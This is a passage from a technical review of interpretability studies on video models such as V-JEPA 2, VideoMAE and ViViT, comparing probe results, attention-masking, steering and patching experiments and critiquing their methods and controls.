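$$f_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\ell,i}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} f_\ell + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. An MLP probe puts a small neural network in place of the linear step. An attentive probe skips the averaging and uses attention to select and combine individual tokens.

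Suppose a cube or a cone goes behind a screen, and a cube or a cone comes out. The clip is impossible if the shape changes. Suppose one unit has the value 1 on tokens that show a cube and −1 on tokens that show a cone. The unit's average over the object's tokens before and after the screen is 1 if a cube stays a cube, −1 if a cone stays a cone, and 0 if the shape changes in either direction. A linear probe can only set a threshold on this average, so it gets at most three of the four cases right. An MLP probe can get all four right by learning that both extremes mean "possible", but then the probe has compared the shapes, and the network has only encoded them.

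An attentive probe can compute even more of the answer itself. The one Punzo and colleagues used is a small transformer, with a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer, each with 16 heads. It could find the tokens from before and after the screen and compare them, even if averaging would blur the difference.

A successful linear probe is therefore better evidence that the network has computed a property, although the probe may rely on a cue that merely correlates with the labels. If the probe fails, the network may still encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't read.

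Punzo and colleagues also retrained their attentive probes on shuffled labels, and the scores fell sharply, so the probes' original success didn't come just from exploiting the structure of the test sets. This control doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed which clips were possible, because a probe trained on shuffled labels would fail in either case.

### A jump one third of the way through

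*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 Large, Huge and Giant, and of several sizes of VideoMAE-v2. The main task came from IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered clips in matched possible and impossible versions. In the impossible versions, an object might vanish, change from a cube into a cone or reverse its path.

In all three V-JEPA 2 models, accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and jumped to about 85–95% roughly one third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output. The pattern was much the same for each type of violation.

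This is the best evidence that latent prediction and masked reconstruction make physical information readable at a similar depth, but only one masked-reconstruction model supports it. Smaller VideoMAE-v2 models showed no reliable jump, which Joseph and colleagues think could be due to their capacity, data or objective. Capacity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since V-JEPA 2 Large showed the jump with only about 300 million parameters.

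The two families also share much of their architecture. Both use tubelets 16 pixels square and 2 frames long, and both let every token attend to every other. If physical information appears at the same depth in both, the cause could be this shared design or something the objectives have in common.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, probed another small masked-reconstruction model, the base-sized VideoMAE, on 360 IntPhys clips. Probe accuracy was 69.8% after the first of the model's 12 layers and peaked at 70.1% in the sixth. Alam considers this consistent with a Physics Emergence Zone, but a gain of 0.3 percentage points after the first layer is too small to show emergence.

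Even the 70% needs caution, because Alam reversed a probe's answers whenever it scored below 50% on the validation clips and reported the resulting accuracy. Alam describes the data splits as stratified, which balances the labels but doesn't keep matched versions of a scene together. If the possible version of a scene was in the training set and the impossible version was in the test set, a probe that merely recognised the scene would tend to give the wrong answer, score below 50%, and look successful after the reversal. Joseph and colleagues used grouped splits, which should prevent this.

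### Speed before direction

To find out what changes at the jump, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a single ball rolling in one of 8 directions, at one of 7 speeds, from one of 7 starting positions. Another 280 clips showed the ball accelerating. Probes decoded speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction could be decoded reliably only at the Physics Emergence Zone.

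In the abstract of the July version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Joseph and colleagues write more precisely that physical variables become "linearly accessible" at the zone. Under this wording, the information could already exist in another form in earlier layers.

Probes on individual tokens suggest that it does. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, signals about direction are already present but scattered over many tokens and tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24, single tokens begin to carry enough information for a probe to read direction. A probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half only from about this depth onward.

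A rolling ball may help explain why speed appears before direction. A ball rolling right covers floor at its right edge and uncovers floor at its left edge, and a ball rolling left does the reverse. If a layer registers each local change but not how the changes are arranged, its average over the frame is the same for both clips. The total amount of change still reveals the speed. To get the direction, the network has to combine signals from different places, which takes attention and therefore some depth.

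Joseph and colleagues then ran four control tasks on V-JEPA 2 Large to check whether all information becomes readable one third of the way through the model. Telling shuffled videos from intact ones produced a jump at that depth, but counting objects, classifying still images from ImageNet and naming actions in Something-Something-v2 did not. They conclude that the zone is specific to tasks that require coherence over time.

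The action result fits this conclusion less well than the others. Joseph and colleagues argue that single frames or short-range cues could in principle be enough for Something-Something-v2, but the TimeSformer that attended only within each frame lost more than 20 points on it. Some of the dataset's classes differ only in direction, such as pushing something from left to right or from right to left. Accuracy should rise on at least those classes when direction becomes readable. Perhaps it does, but the rise is not visible in an average over 174 classes.

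### Near-orthogonal subspaces

Direction of motion and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the network might use direction to tell possible clips from impossible ones. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the parts of activation space that carry each property. For each one, they trained a linear probe, removed the dimension it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until performance approached chance. From the zone onwards, most layers of V-JEPA 2 Large had 66 to 136 dimensions for direction of motion and 7 to 15 for plausibility.

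The average angle between the motion subspaces and the plausibility subspace was 69 to 83 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse its representation of direction to judge plausibility.

Their own random baseline shows why this conclusion is less secure than the angles suggest. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random subspace of $k$ dimensions captures on average

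$$\frac{k}{d}$$

of any other subspace. For V-JEPA 2 Large, $d$ is 1,024, so a direction subspace of 66 to 136 dimensions should capture 6% to 13% of the plausibility subspace by chance. The measured overlap was 7% to 13%. In the last four layers the direction subspace grew to 400 dimensions and the angle fell to about 52 degrees. Chance would give an overlap of 39% there, and the measured overlap was again 39%. The angles therefore mostly reflect how many dimensions the probes used.

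An overlap at chance level is good evidence of separation only if the probes found the directions that the network uses. That is doubtful, because with 392 clips in 1,024 dimensions, many different probes fit the data equally well. Where the data don't determine a probe's weights, the weights stay close to their random starting values, so even two probes for the same property could be at a wide angle to each other. One could measure this angle by training two direction probes on separate halves of the ball clips.

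### Why the ranking changes with the benchmark and the probe

Joseph and colleagues found that physical information appears at the same depth under different objectives, at least in large models. Punzo and colleagues asked which objective makes physical information easiest to read. They probed three generations of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video by removing noise step by step.

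Their two benchmarks have strict scoring rules. IntPhys2 groups its clips into scenes of four, and a probe gets credit for a scene only if it ranks the plausibility of all four clips consistently. If that means scoring both possible clips above both impossible ones, random scores would succeed in one scene out of six (16.7%). Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) consists of pairs of nearly identical clips, and Punzo and colleagues kept the pairs in which one clip is plausible and the other isn't. Pair consistency requires the right answer for both clips. A probe that can't tell the clips apart gives both the same answer, so it scores 50% on clips and zero on pairs.

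The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs that each probe got right at its best layer, for one random seed:

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.0 | 45.1 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 87.3 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 | 86.8 | 94.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 60.8 | 42.3 | 70.8 | 94.9 |
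| VideoMAE | 35.3 | 35.3 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 64.4 | 92.0 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 62.7 | 37.7 | 66.1 | 91.1 |
| LTX-Video | 49.0 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 68.9 | 84.2 |

V-JEPA is 23 points ahead of VideoMAE on MVP with an MLP probe, but only 3 points ahead with an attentive probe. Both networks seem to retain most of the information, but more of V-JEPA's remains after averaging over tokens, while recovering VideoMAE's requires a probe that can process tokens separately. LTX-Video's rank depends even more on the probe. It has the highest linear score on MVP and the lowest attentive score on both benchmarks, although Punzo and colleagues could choose its best result from 40 combinations of layer and noise level, compared with four layers for each encoder.

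The ranking on IntPhys2 is much less certain because the test set has only 51 scenes, so each scene changes a score by about two percentage points. With the attentive probe, V-JEPA 2 leads VideoMAE by one scene, 40 to 39, but VideoMAE scores highest when averaged over three seeds, at 73.9%.

The choice and training of the probe can change the results considerably. In an earlier version of the study, the attentive probe on VideoMAE-v2 scored 15.7% on IntPhys2, about chance level, and Punzo and colleagues suspected that unstable training was the cause. They concluded then that the V-JEPA family had the most accessible and robust representations. In the later version, VideoMAE-v2 scores 62.7%. The encoder appears to be the same, so the 47-point difference comes from how the probe was trained and which layer it used.

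The benchmarks also differ in how much probes rely on frame order. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the MVP clips, the MLP probes' scores fell by 25 to 48 points. These drops may overstate the probes' reliance on order, because the probes were never trained on shuffled clips. On IntPhys2, shuffling did not change the scores of the linear and attentive probes on V-JEPA 2.1, so those probes must use cues that don't depend on order, such as which objects appear in the clip. IntPhys2 also has only 604 training clips, compared with about 5,900 for MVP, which puts probes with many parameters at a disadvantage.

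The V-JEPA and VideoMAE models in the table both have 32 layers and about 630 million parameters. But V-JEPA processes clips at 384 pixels and VideoMAE at 224, which gives V-JEPA almost three times as many tokens.

Punzo and colleagues therefore added a comparison of five ViT-L encoders, each with 24 layers and about 304 million parameters. This rules out size as an explanation, but the models still differ in training data, and their resolutions range from 224 to 384 pixels. In the later version, they no longer claim an overall winner and conclude that accessibility depends much more on the benchmark and the probe than on a simple hierarchy of objectives or model sizes.

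### Four depths are too few to find a jump

Punzo and colleagues probed each encoder at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth. With an MLP probe on IntPhys2, V-JEPA scored 15.7% at a quarter of the depth and 45.1% at half, then stayed flat. These scores are consistent with a jump one third of the way through the encoder, a jump 45% of the way through, or a steady climb between the first two measurements. The study can neither confirm nor refute the Physics Emergence Zone, because the zone lies between those two measurements.

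The samples are more useful for locating the peak, and here the results differ from those of Joseph and colleagues. On MVP, again with MLP probes, V-JEPA rose from 59.5% at a quarter of the depth to 87.3% at the last layer. VideoMAE rose from 50.5% to 64.4% at three quarters of the depth, then fell to 62.6%. Much of the relevant information was therefore readable before the zone, and the best layers came late. On IntPhys2, the peaks were mostly between half and three quarters of the depth. The tasks and probes differ from those in the earlier study, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they show that physical information doesn't always peak in the middle third.

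In *What, Where, and How*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Musa, Forghani and colleagues trained lightweight probes on the layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. In both models, the probes detected camera motion best at 60–70% of the model's depth. They scored above 90 there on ROC AUC, the percentage of cases in which a probe scores a random positive clip above a random negative one. The best depth was again similar under the two objectives, but it was twice the depth at which Joseph and colleagues found the direction of a ball.

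On intuitive physics, however, Musa and colleagues found that both models scored near chance. Joseph and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, had reported accuracies of 85–95% for models from the same families. Differences in the clips or probes could explain the discrepancy, which is a reason not to treat any single accuracy as a property of the model.

### Surprise scores and pixel prediction

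A test that needs no probe comes from developmental psychology. As Quanta Magazine (2025) describes it, a researcher hides a glass of water behind a board and moves the board towards the glass. Many six-month-old infants show surprise if the board keeps going as though the glass weren't there.

For a network, surprise means prediction error. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues applied this to V-JEPA. In the notation of V-JEPA's training loss, the surprise at a given moment is

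$$S = \big\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x_{\text{past}}), \Delta) - \bar{E}_\theta(x)_{\text{future}} \big\rVert_1 ,$$

the distance between the features predicted for the next frames and the features that the slow copy of the encoder then computes. The network passes if the impossible clip produces more surprise than its possible counterpart.

V-JEPA did well on this test, particularly on object permanence, continuity and constancy of shape, according to The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right about AI again*. The article also reports that 128 hours of training video were enough for the model to learn basic concepts, and that a version with 115 million parameters still showed strong results. Models that predict pixels scored closer to chance.

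That need not conflict with the successful probes on VideoMAE, which was trained to predict pixels, because the two tests measure different things. A probe receives the activations for a whole clip, including the violation, and learns from labels which patterns matter. A surprise score depends on the network's own prediction and on the space in which the error is measured.

Pixel error can fail as a measure of plausibility even when the prediction is sensible. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the network's prediction treats five exit positions as equally likely. Under squared error, the best prediction is a faint ball, with a brightness of 0.2, at all five positions. If the ball appears at one of them, the error is

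$$(1-0.2)^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.80.$$

If the ball never appears, the error is only $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.20$. The impossible clip gets the lower surprise score, even though the network predicted a ball. In feature space, the target might include a unit for "a ball is present" that has the same value whichever of the five positions the ball is in. The network can predict that value exactly, so the error rises when the ball vanishes.

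So a poor surprise score for a pixel predictor does not show that its encoder lacks the information. An experiment by Joseph and colleagues supports distinguishing surprise scores from what the encoder represents. They trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor from scratch on each layer of the frozen Large encoder and measured surprise. The middle layers gave the best results, but the first layer also did well, even though probes had performed poorly on the encoder's early layers. The predictor presumably built the information it needed from less processed features. The depth at which physical information appears therefore depends partly on how it is read out.

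### No curve for a supervised video model

Chereddy's test on ViViT is the closest thing to a layerwise probe of a label-trained video model, but it used only one pair of bowling clips, so it can't show at what depth the network constructs physical information.

The training objective may affect where the jump appears, because Kinetics labels do little to reward combining local changes into a direction of motion. A network trained on them from scratch might show the jump later than V-JEPA 2 does, or not at all. A VideoMAE fine-tuned on the same labels could still retain the jump from its masked-reconstruction pretraining.

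## Do the same components do the work in different models?

A probe may be able to read a ball's direction from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that this can happen, and so can the reverse, where the network depends on information that a probe can't read. They fine-tuned an image transformer, already trained on ImageNet labels, to count black squares and rectangles. Each object filled its grid cells exactly, so they could follow it as a token.

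In the last layers, a probe on one object's token predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet replacing a token could change the answer from 1 to 2. The classifier's answer depends on a separate token, so a count can't affect the answer if it reaches an object's token too late for attention to move it to the separate one. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern across 20 pairs of images, though they call their explanation preliminary.

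To find out which components a video model relies on, researchers have to change them. They have done this in both supervised and self-supervised models, but not in a way that makes the results comparable.

### Three kinds of intervention

Let $m(x)$ be a measure of the model's output on clip $x$, such as the score for "rolling right" minus the score for "rolling left". Ablation replaces the output $a_c$ of a component $c$ with a constant $\bar{a}_c$ and records the loss:

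$$\Delta_c = m(x) - m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow \bar{a}_c).$$

The constant can be zero or the component's average output over many clips. The average is usually safer, because zeros can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports such an error in self-supervised image models.

Activation patching uses a source clip $x_s$ and a target clip $x_t$. It copies the component's activation from the source run into the target run and measures how much of the difference between the two outputs this restores:

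$$r_c = \frac{m(x_t \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x_s)) - m(x_t)}{m(x_s) - m(x_t)}.$$

Suppose the ball rolls right in the source clip, which scores 4, and left in the target clip, which scores −4. If patching one attention block raises the target's score to 2, then $r_c = 6/8 = 0.75$.

Two controls help show what the patch transferred. The first patches from a source text that follows the same rule with different words, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does in language models. Any effect that remains can't depend on the particular words. For video, the source would be a clip with the same motion but a different ball and background. The second control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the supposed circuit.

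Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, $h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha v$, and measuring how $m$ changes with the strength $\alpha$. A random vector of the same length is the natural control.

All of this depends on the choice of $m$. A classifier supplies class scores, but a self-supervised encoder without its training decoder or predictor supplies only activations, so researchers usually attach a probe and use its output as $m$. The intervention then shows a change in the probe's output, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's own behavior. The evidence is weaker still if the probe is attached at the edited layer, because none of the network's own computation lies between the edit and the measurement.

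### Suppressing local attention in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues found that direction of motion and physical plausibility become readable about one third of the way through V-JEPA 2. At the same depth, some attention heads become unusually local, attending mostly to tokens close in space and time. To test whether this locality matters, they blocked attention to nearby tokens in those layers and rescaled the remaining weights.

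One mask blocks everything within a certain number of patches, at any time. Another blocks everything within a certain number of time steps (two frames each), anywhere in the frame. The table shows the results for several masks. Direction is scored by $R^2$, the share of variation that a probe explains, and IntPhys accuracy is for telling possible clips from impossible ones:

| Blocked attention | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
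|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step, both masks | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last row is the striking one. Direction almost disappears, while the accuracy of classifying still images barely changes.

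The size of the mask doesn't explain this. V-JEPA 2 has 8 time steps of 14 × 14 patches here, so blocking 3 time steps removes 69% of all token pairs. Blocking 3 patches and 1 time step together damages direction information far more, even though it removes only about 42% of pairs, assuming the condition blocks every pair that either mask would block. Apparently, a token can get direction information from its own surroundings at other times or from elsewhere in the frame at nearly the same time, and the information is lost only when both sources are blocked.

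Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility rely on a shared mechanism, local attention in this zone. Their results fit a looser version of that claim better, because the two tasks seem to need different connections, even if both sets are local. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility to chance but leaves direction at 0.83, whereas the combined mask nearly destroys direction but leaves plausibility at 61.7%.

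The controls also have gaps. Joseph and colleagues report no masking of local attention in other layers, so the damage may not be specific to the zone. ImageNet is a weak control for the temporal masks if they fed each still image to the model as a clip of identical frames, because a token cut off from nearby frames could find the same content in distant ones. The heaviest masks also reduce ImageNet accuracy, to as low as 11.2%. They also do not say whether they retrained the probes after masking. If a retrained probe fails, that suggests the information is gone, but an old probe may fail only because the format of the information has changed.

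The choice of models is the main limitation in comparing objectives. Joseph and colleagues probed VideoMAE-v2 and found the jump in its largest version, but they masked attention only in V-JEPA 2, so their causal evidence covers only latent prediction.

### Steering direction takes dozens of dimensions

Joseph and colleagues also steered direction in V-JEPA 2 Large, at layer 8. They built a subspace from successive direction probes, as they had when comparing direction with plausibility. They changed each clip's coordinates within that subspace so that all the probes would output 90 degrees, without changing the rest of the activation. They measured the result with a separate probe trained on other clips.

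Before steering, that probe's reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target, since the clips showed eight different directions. The error stayed above 50 degrees with one to five steering probes and fell to 11.9 degrees with 20 probes, which cover 40 dimensions. In the abstract of the ICML version, Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, which can be steered using far fewer dimensions.

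The held-out probe is a good precaution because it rules out an edit that changes only the outputs of the probes used to design it. But it reads layer 8, the same layer the researchers edited, so the result doesn't depend on whether later layers respond to the new direction. The experiment therefore shows how direction is stored, but not whether V-JEPA 2 uses it.

Redundant storage alone would produce the need for many dimensions. Suppose a layer holds 20 equally strong copies of the direction, and a probe averages them. The ball rolls right (0 degrees), and we want the probe to read 90. Overwriting one copy turns the average by only

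$$\arctan\!\left(\tfrac{1}{19}\right) \approx 3^\circ,$$

and overwriting ten turns it by 45. The network's later layers might read all 20 copies or just one, and in the second case a single well-chosen edit could be enough to change its predictions. The contrast with language models is also uneven. There, researchers typically judge steering by the text that the model produces, such as whether it refuses a request, and an edit has only to tip that outcome. Here it has to set an exact angle in a probe's reading.

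### Steering plausibility in VideoMAE

Alam tested steering on the base-sized VideoMAE, a masked-reconstruction model, using plausibility in IntPhys as the variable. Alam trained a linear probe for plausibility at the sixth of 12 layers, with 216 clips for training, 72 for validation and 72 for testing, then added the probe's steering vector to every token.

The effects appear very large. Before steering, the probe's average probability that a clip was impossible was 0.595. Steering at a strength of +5 raised it to 1.000, and a strength of −5 lowered it to about zero. The positive vector flipped the classification of 25% of the test clips and the negative vector flipped 75%. The negative vector flipped more because the probe had already classified about three quarters of the clips as impossible, although only half were.

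These effects follow from arithmetic, because the probe that measures the change is the one that supplied the vector. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $f$ the average of the tokens and $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, steering changes the probe's score from $w^{\top}f + b$ to

$$w^{\top}(f + \alpha v) + b = w^{\top}f + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert .$$

The score rises by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ whatever the clip shows. A vector from a probe trained on random labels would raise that probe's score equally well. The strength at which the effect saturates depends on the length of $w$ and on the scores before steering.

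Alam's test of layer specificity has a similar problem. Alam added the same vector at each layer in turn, which flipped 25% of clips in the first six layers and none in the last six, and takes this as evidence that the effect is localised. But the probe's input comes from the sixth layer, so changes made in later layers can't affect it. The effect of adding the vector at earlier layers is less trivial, though the residual stream carries any addition forward by default.

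Alam also cites the 85-degree angle between the steering vector and a random vector as a sign that the steering vector has meaningful structure, but the angle can't show this because its distribution is the same for any fixed vector. A more informative control would have been to steer with random vectors and compare their effects with the steering vector's later in the model, such as on a separate probe at the last layer or on the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder fills in. Alam suggests decoding the steered activations as future work. The study shows that a linear probe responds to its own weight vector, which is not yet evidence that VideoMAE uses plausibility for anything.

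### Patching a strike into a gutter ball

The supervised case is Chereddy's pair of bowling clips, a strike and a gutter ball. After patching a single attention or MLP block from ViViT's strike run into its gutter run, Chereddy measured how much of the difference between the two runs reappeared at the last layer. Counting layers from 0 to 11, the recovery was:

| Layer | Attention block | MLP block |
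|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 6 | 44% | 49% |
| 7 | 40% | 43% |
| 8 | 38% | 42% |
| 9 | 44% | 59% |
| 10 | 48% | 43% |

MLP blocks recover more than attention in six of the seven layers, averaging 50% against 45%. Chereddy infers from this gap that attention gathers evidence and MLP blocks compose it.

The formula behind these percentages can't support that reading. With $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ as the change that the patch causes at the last layer and $\Delta_{\text{strike}}$ as the original difference between the runs, it is

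$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patch}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{strike}}\rVert}\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\Delta_{\text{patch}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{strike}}\big)\times 100 .$$

The formula compares the length of the change with the length of the original difference, and uses the direction of the change only to set the sign of the result. Suppose the original difference is $(100, 0)$ and a patch causes the change $(1, 60)$. Almost none of that change points towards the strike, yet the formula gives 60%. Projecting the change onto the original difference would give 1%. So a high percentage may mean only that a block writes a large vector. The percentages in the table also add up to 672%, so they should not be read as shares of a total effect.

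Copying an MLP block's output also copies evidence from earlier components. In the strike run, the block computed that output from tokens that attention had already updated with information about the strike, so the patch can't isolate what the MLP block itself contributed.

Using only one pair of clips is the larger problem. The probe scored perfectly at layer 0, which suggests that the clips differ in superficial ways, and Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may rely on features of this pair, such as background textures. The growing distance between the two runs doesn't settle whether it does. Chereddy also says this distance increases by over 300%, but the rise from 75 to 250 is about 233%. Patching between clips of two different strikes would show how much "recovery" appears when the outcome is the same.

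ViViT labels both clips "bowling", so there was no difference in label for the patch to change. The patch's effect was measured inside the network, as in the two self-supervised studies, even though ViViT has a classifier.

### Why the three studies can't be compared

| Model | Objective | Intervention | Variable | Clips tested | Effect measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | Masking local attention | Direction, plausibility | Rendered ball clips, IntPhys | Probes |
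| V-JEPA 2 Large | Latent prediction | Steering a subspace | Direction | 103 | New probe at the edited layer |
| VideoMAE-Base | Masked reconstruction | Steering with one vector | Plausibility | 72 | The probe that supplied the vector |
| ViViT | Labels | Patching single blocks | Strike or gutter ball | 1 pair | Activations at the last layer |

No intervention has been applied to more than one model. Plausibility is the only property tested by intervention under two training objectives, and the interventions differ. Alam found that removing two or three directions from VideoMAE brought a plausibility probe close to chance, while Joseph and colleagues had to remove 7 to 15 for most layers of V-JEPA 2 from the zone onwards. These counts are hard to compare because Alam's probe started at 70%, so a smaller drop brought it close to chance.

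### The same ablation in four encoders

*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) comes much closer to a fair comparison, although it again lacks a supervised model. Yang, Liu and Nie ran the same ablations on V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE-v2, which all have 24 layers of 16 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced a random quarter of the 384 heads with their average outputs, retrained a linear probe and recorded its accuracy. A head's importance is the average drop in accuracy over the trials in which it was replaced.

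They ranked the heads on naming actions and removed the top quarter. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on that task and three others: naming activities with musical instruments, telling left from right in pushes and pulls, and telling successful actions from failed or pretended ones.

| Model | Objective | Action | Instrument | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
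| V-JEPA | Latent prediction | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE | Masked reconstruction | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Masked reconstruction | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

In all four models, the heads that matter for actions also matter for the other tasks. The drop in direction accuracy is two to three times as large in the latent-prediction models, a bigger difference than chance variation in 280 test clips would explain. Those models may use the same heads for direction as for actions, while the masked-reconstruction models don't. Another possible explanation is that direction was harder to read from the VideoMAEs to begin with, so their probes started closer to 50%, which is chance on a two-way task, and had less room to fall. There are only two models per objective, and they also differ in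 training data.

The more interesting similarity is that the models rely on local heads. Removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range lowered V-JEPA's score on actions by 43.6 points, more than removing the quarter ranked most important individually. The effect was similar in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, while in VideoMAE the two removals lowered the score by similar amounts. This extends the finding about local attention in V-JEPA 2 to masked reconstruction and is the best causal evidence that the two objectives lead networks to rely on the same type of component.

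The heads in different models may still compute different things. In V-JEPA, Yang and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the local heads with a fixed pattern that depends only on the distance and direction between tokens. This recovered 56% of the loss. Much of these heads' work is therefore collecting information from neighbouring tokens in the same way for every clip, and networks with quite different circuits could all need to do that.

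A head's importance also depends on the rest of the network. When Yang and colleagues kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads and retrained the MLP blocks without labels, accuracy partly recovered. They retrained the probe after every ablation, so the accuracy after each ablation measures what the probe can still decode. In V-JEPA 2, removing the least important quarter of heads raised action accuracy by 12.9 points, presumably in part because the researchers ranked the heads and tested them on the same clips.

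### An intervention that would allow a comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study that runs the same causal test on both a supervised and a self-supervised video model. The tools for one exist, since Joseph and colleagues' Prisma toolkit supports both ViViT, which never had masked pretraining, and the self-supervised V-JEPA.

Direction of motion would be a good variable to test because it allows almost perfectly matched pairs of clips. Reversing a clip of a ball rolling at constant speed changes the ball's direction but leaves each frame unchanged, so a probe or patch could not rely on the background, as it could with the two bowling clips. A researcher would run the same pairs through both networks and patch the same type of block, attention or MLP, in each, one block at a time and at matching relative depths.

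The effect of a patch must also be measured the same way in both networks. One option is to train a linear readout of direction on each network's last layer, using separate clips, and then freeze it. A patch in an early or middle layer could then affect the readout only through the network's own later layers. The restored fraction $r_c$ would measure the effect on the same scale in both networks, and patches from clips with the same direction but a different ball would show whether the effect depends on appearance. Because the readout is added to each network, the researcher should also check the supervised model's class scores, if its labels distinguish directions, and the self-supervised model's predicted features or pixels.

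If patching attention blocks at about one third of the depth restored most of the direction information in both networks, both would be using the same type of component at the same stage. If attention blocks restored it in one network and MLP blocks in the other, the mechanisms would differ even if the probe curves were identical. Small effects everywhere would be harder to interpret, because patching single blocks could miss a redundant mechanism. In V-JEPA 2, direction information survived when either attention mask was applied alone and vanished only when both were applied. The researcher would therefore need to patch groups of blocks, using the same group size in each network.

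## Where do video models with different objectives differ?

V-JEPA and VideoMAE both rely on local attention heads, and physical information becomes decodable at a similar depth in their largest versions. But they respond quite differently when a clip is damaged or played backwards, and models trained on text or labels differ from both. The evidence is mostly probe accuracies and distances between activations, which show what information can be decoded and how activations are arranged, but not what causal role they play.

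### Early comparisons

Label-trained and self-supervised features already differed before masked pretraining became common. *Video Representation Learning by Recognizing Temporal Transformations* (2020) trained a network to recognise how a clip's timing had changed. Its features did better than label-trained ones on tasks that depend on temporal dynamics, but scored only 1.0% once the clips had no dynamics. Maps of the pixels that influenced each network showed that the self-supervised one focused on moving objects and people, probably because its training task rewarded little else.

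Another self-supervised task could therefore produce quite different features. *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, a study included in Sarkar's *Multimodal Learning from Videos* (2025), tested this more broadly by comparing contrastive, non-contrastive and masked-reconstruction models with a supervised baseline on 17 pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. Video models generally struggled when an action appeared in an unfamiliar context, but masked-reconstruction and supervised models held up better, so performance on context did not separate supervised from self-supervised models. Contrastive models did well when the viewpoint changed.

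The choice of test also matters. Thoker, Doughty and colleagues ran over 500 experiments with nine self-supervised methods and concluded that the usual benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a method generalises (*How Severe Is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?*).

### Four encoders, one readout

In the broadest recent comparison, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) froze four encoders of about 300 million parameters each: V-JEPA 2.1 and V-JEPA 2 (latent prediction), VideoMAEv2 (masked reconstruction), and VideoPrism (contrast with text plus a masked objective). They trained an attentive probe of the same design on each encoder to name the 174 actions in Something-Something-v2, then tested the probes on disturbed clips.

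Even on intact clips, probe scores varied widely between encoders, from 71.8% on V-JEPA 2.1 and 70.1% on V-JEPA 2 to 51.8% on VideoMAEv2 and 29.9% on VideoPrism. The choice of pixels or features as the prediction target can hardly explain the 18-point gap between V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, because when Bardes and colleagues trained one network for each target on the same videos with the same masks, the two differed by 0.2 points on this dataset.

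VideoPrism's score is surprisingly low. A TimeSformer whose attention stayed within single frames reached 36.6%, although it had the advantage of training all its weights on the task. Alrasheed and colleagues could check their setup against a published result only for the original V-JEPA, where they measured 70.3% and the published figure was 69.5%. VideoPrism's score may therefore be low partly because of how they ran the model.

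On 500 clips corrupted with blur, snow, pixelation, noise, brightness changes and elastic distortion, V-JEPA 2.1 had the highest accuracy at every severity, followed by V-JEPA 2. A proposed explanation is that a pixel loss penalises every error in texture or lighting, while a feature loss lets the encoder ignore such details.

### How features can barely move and still stop working

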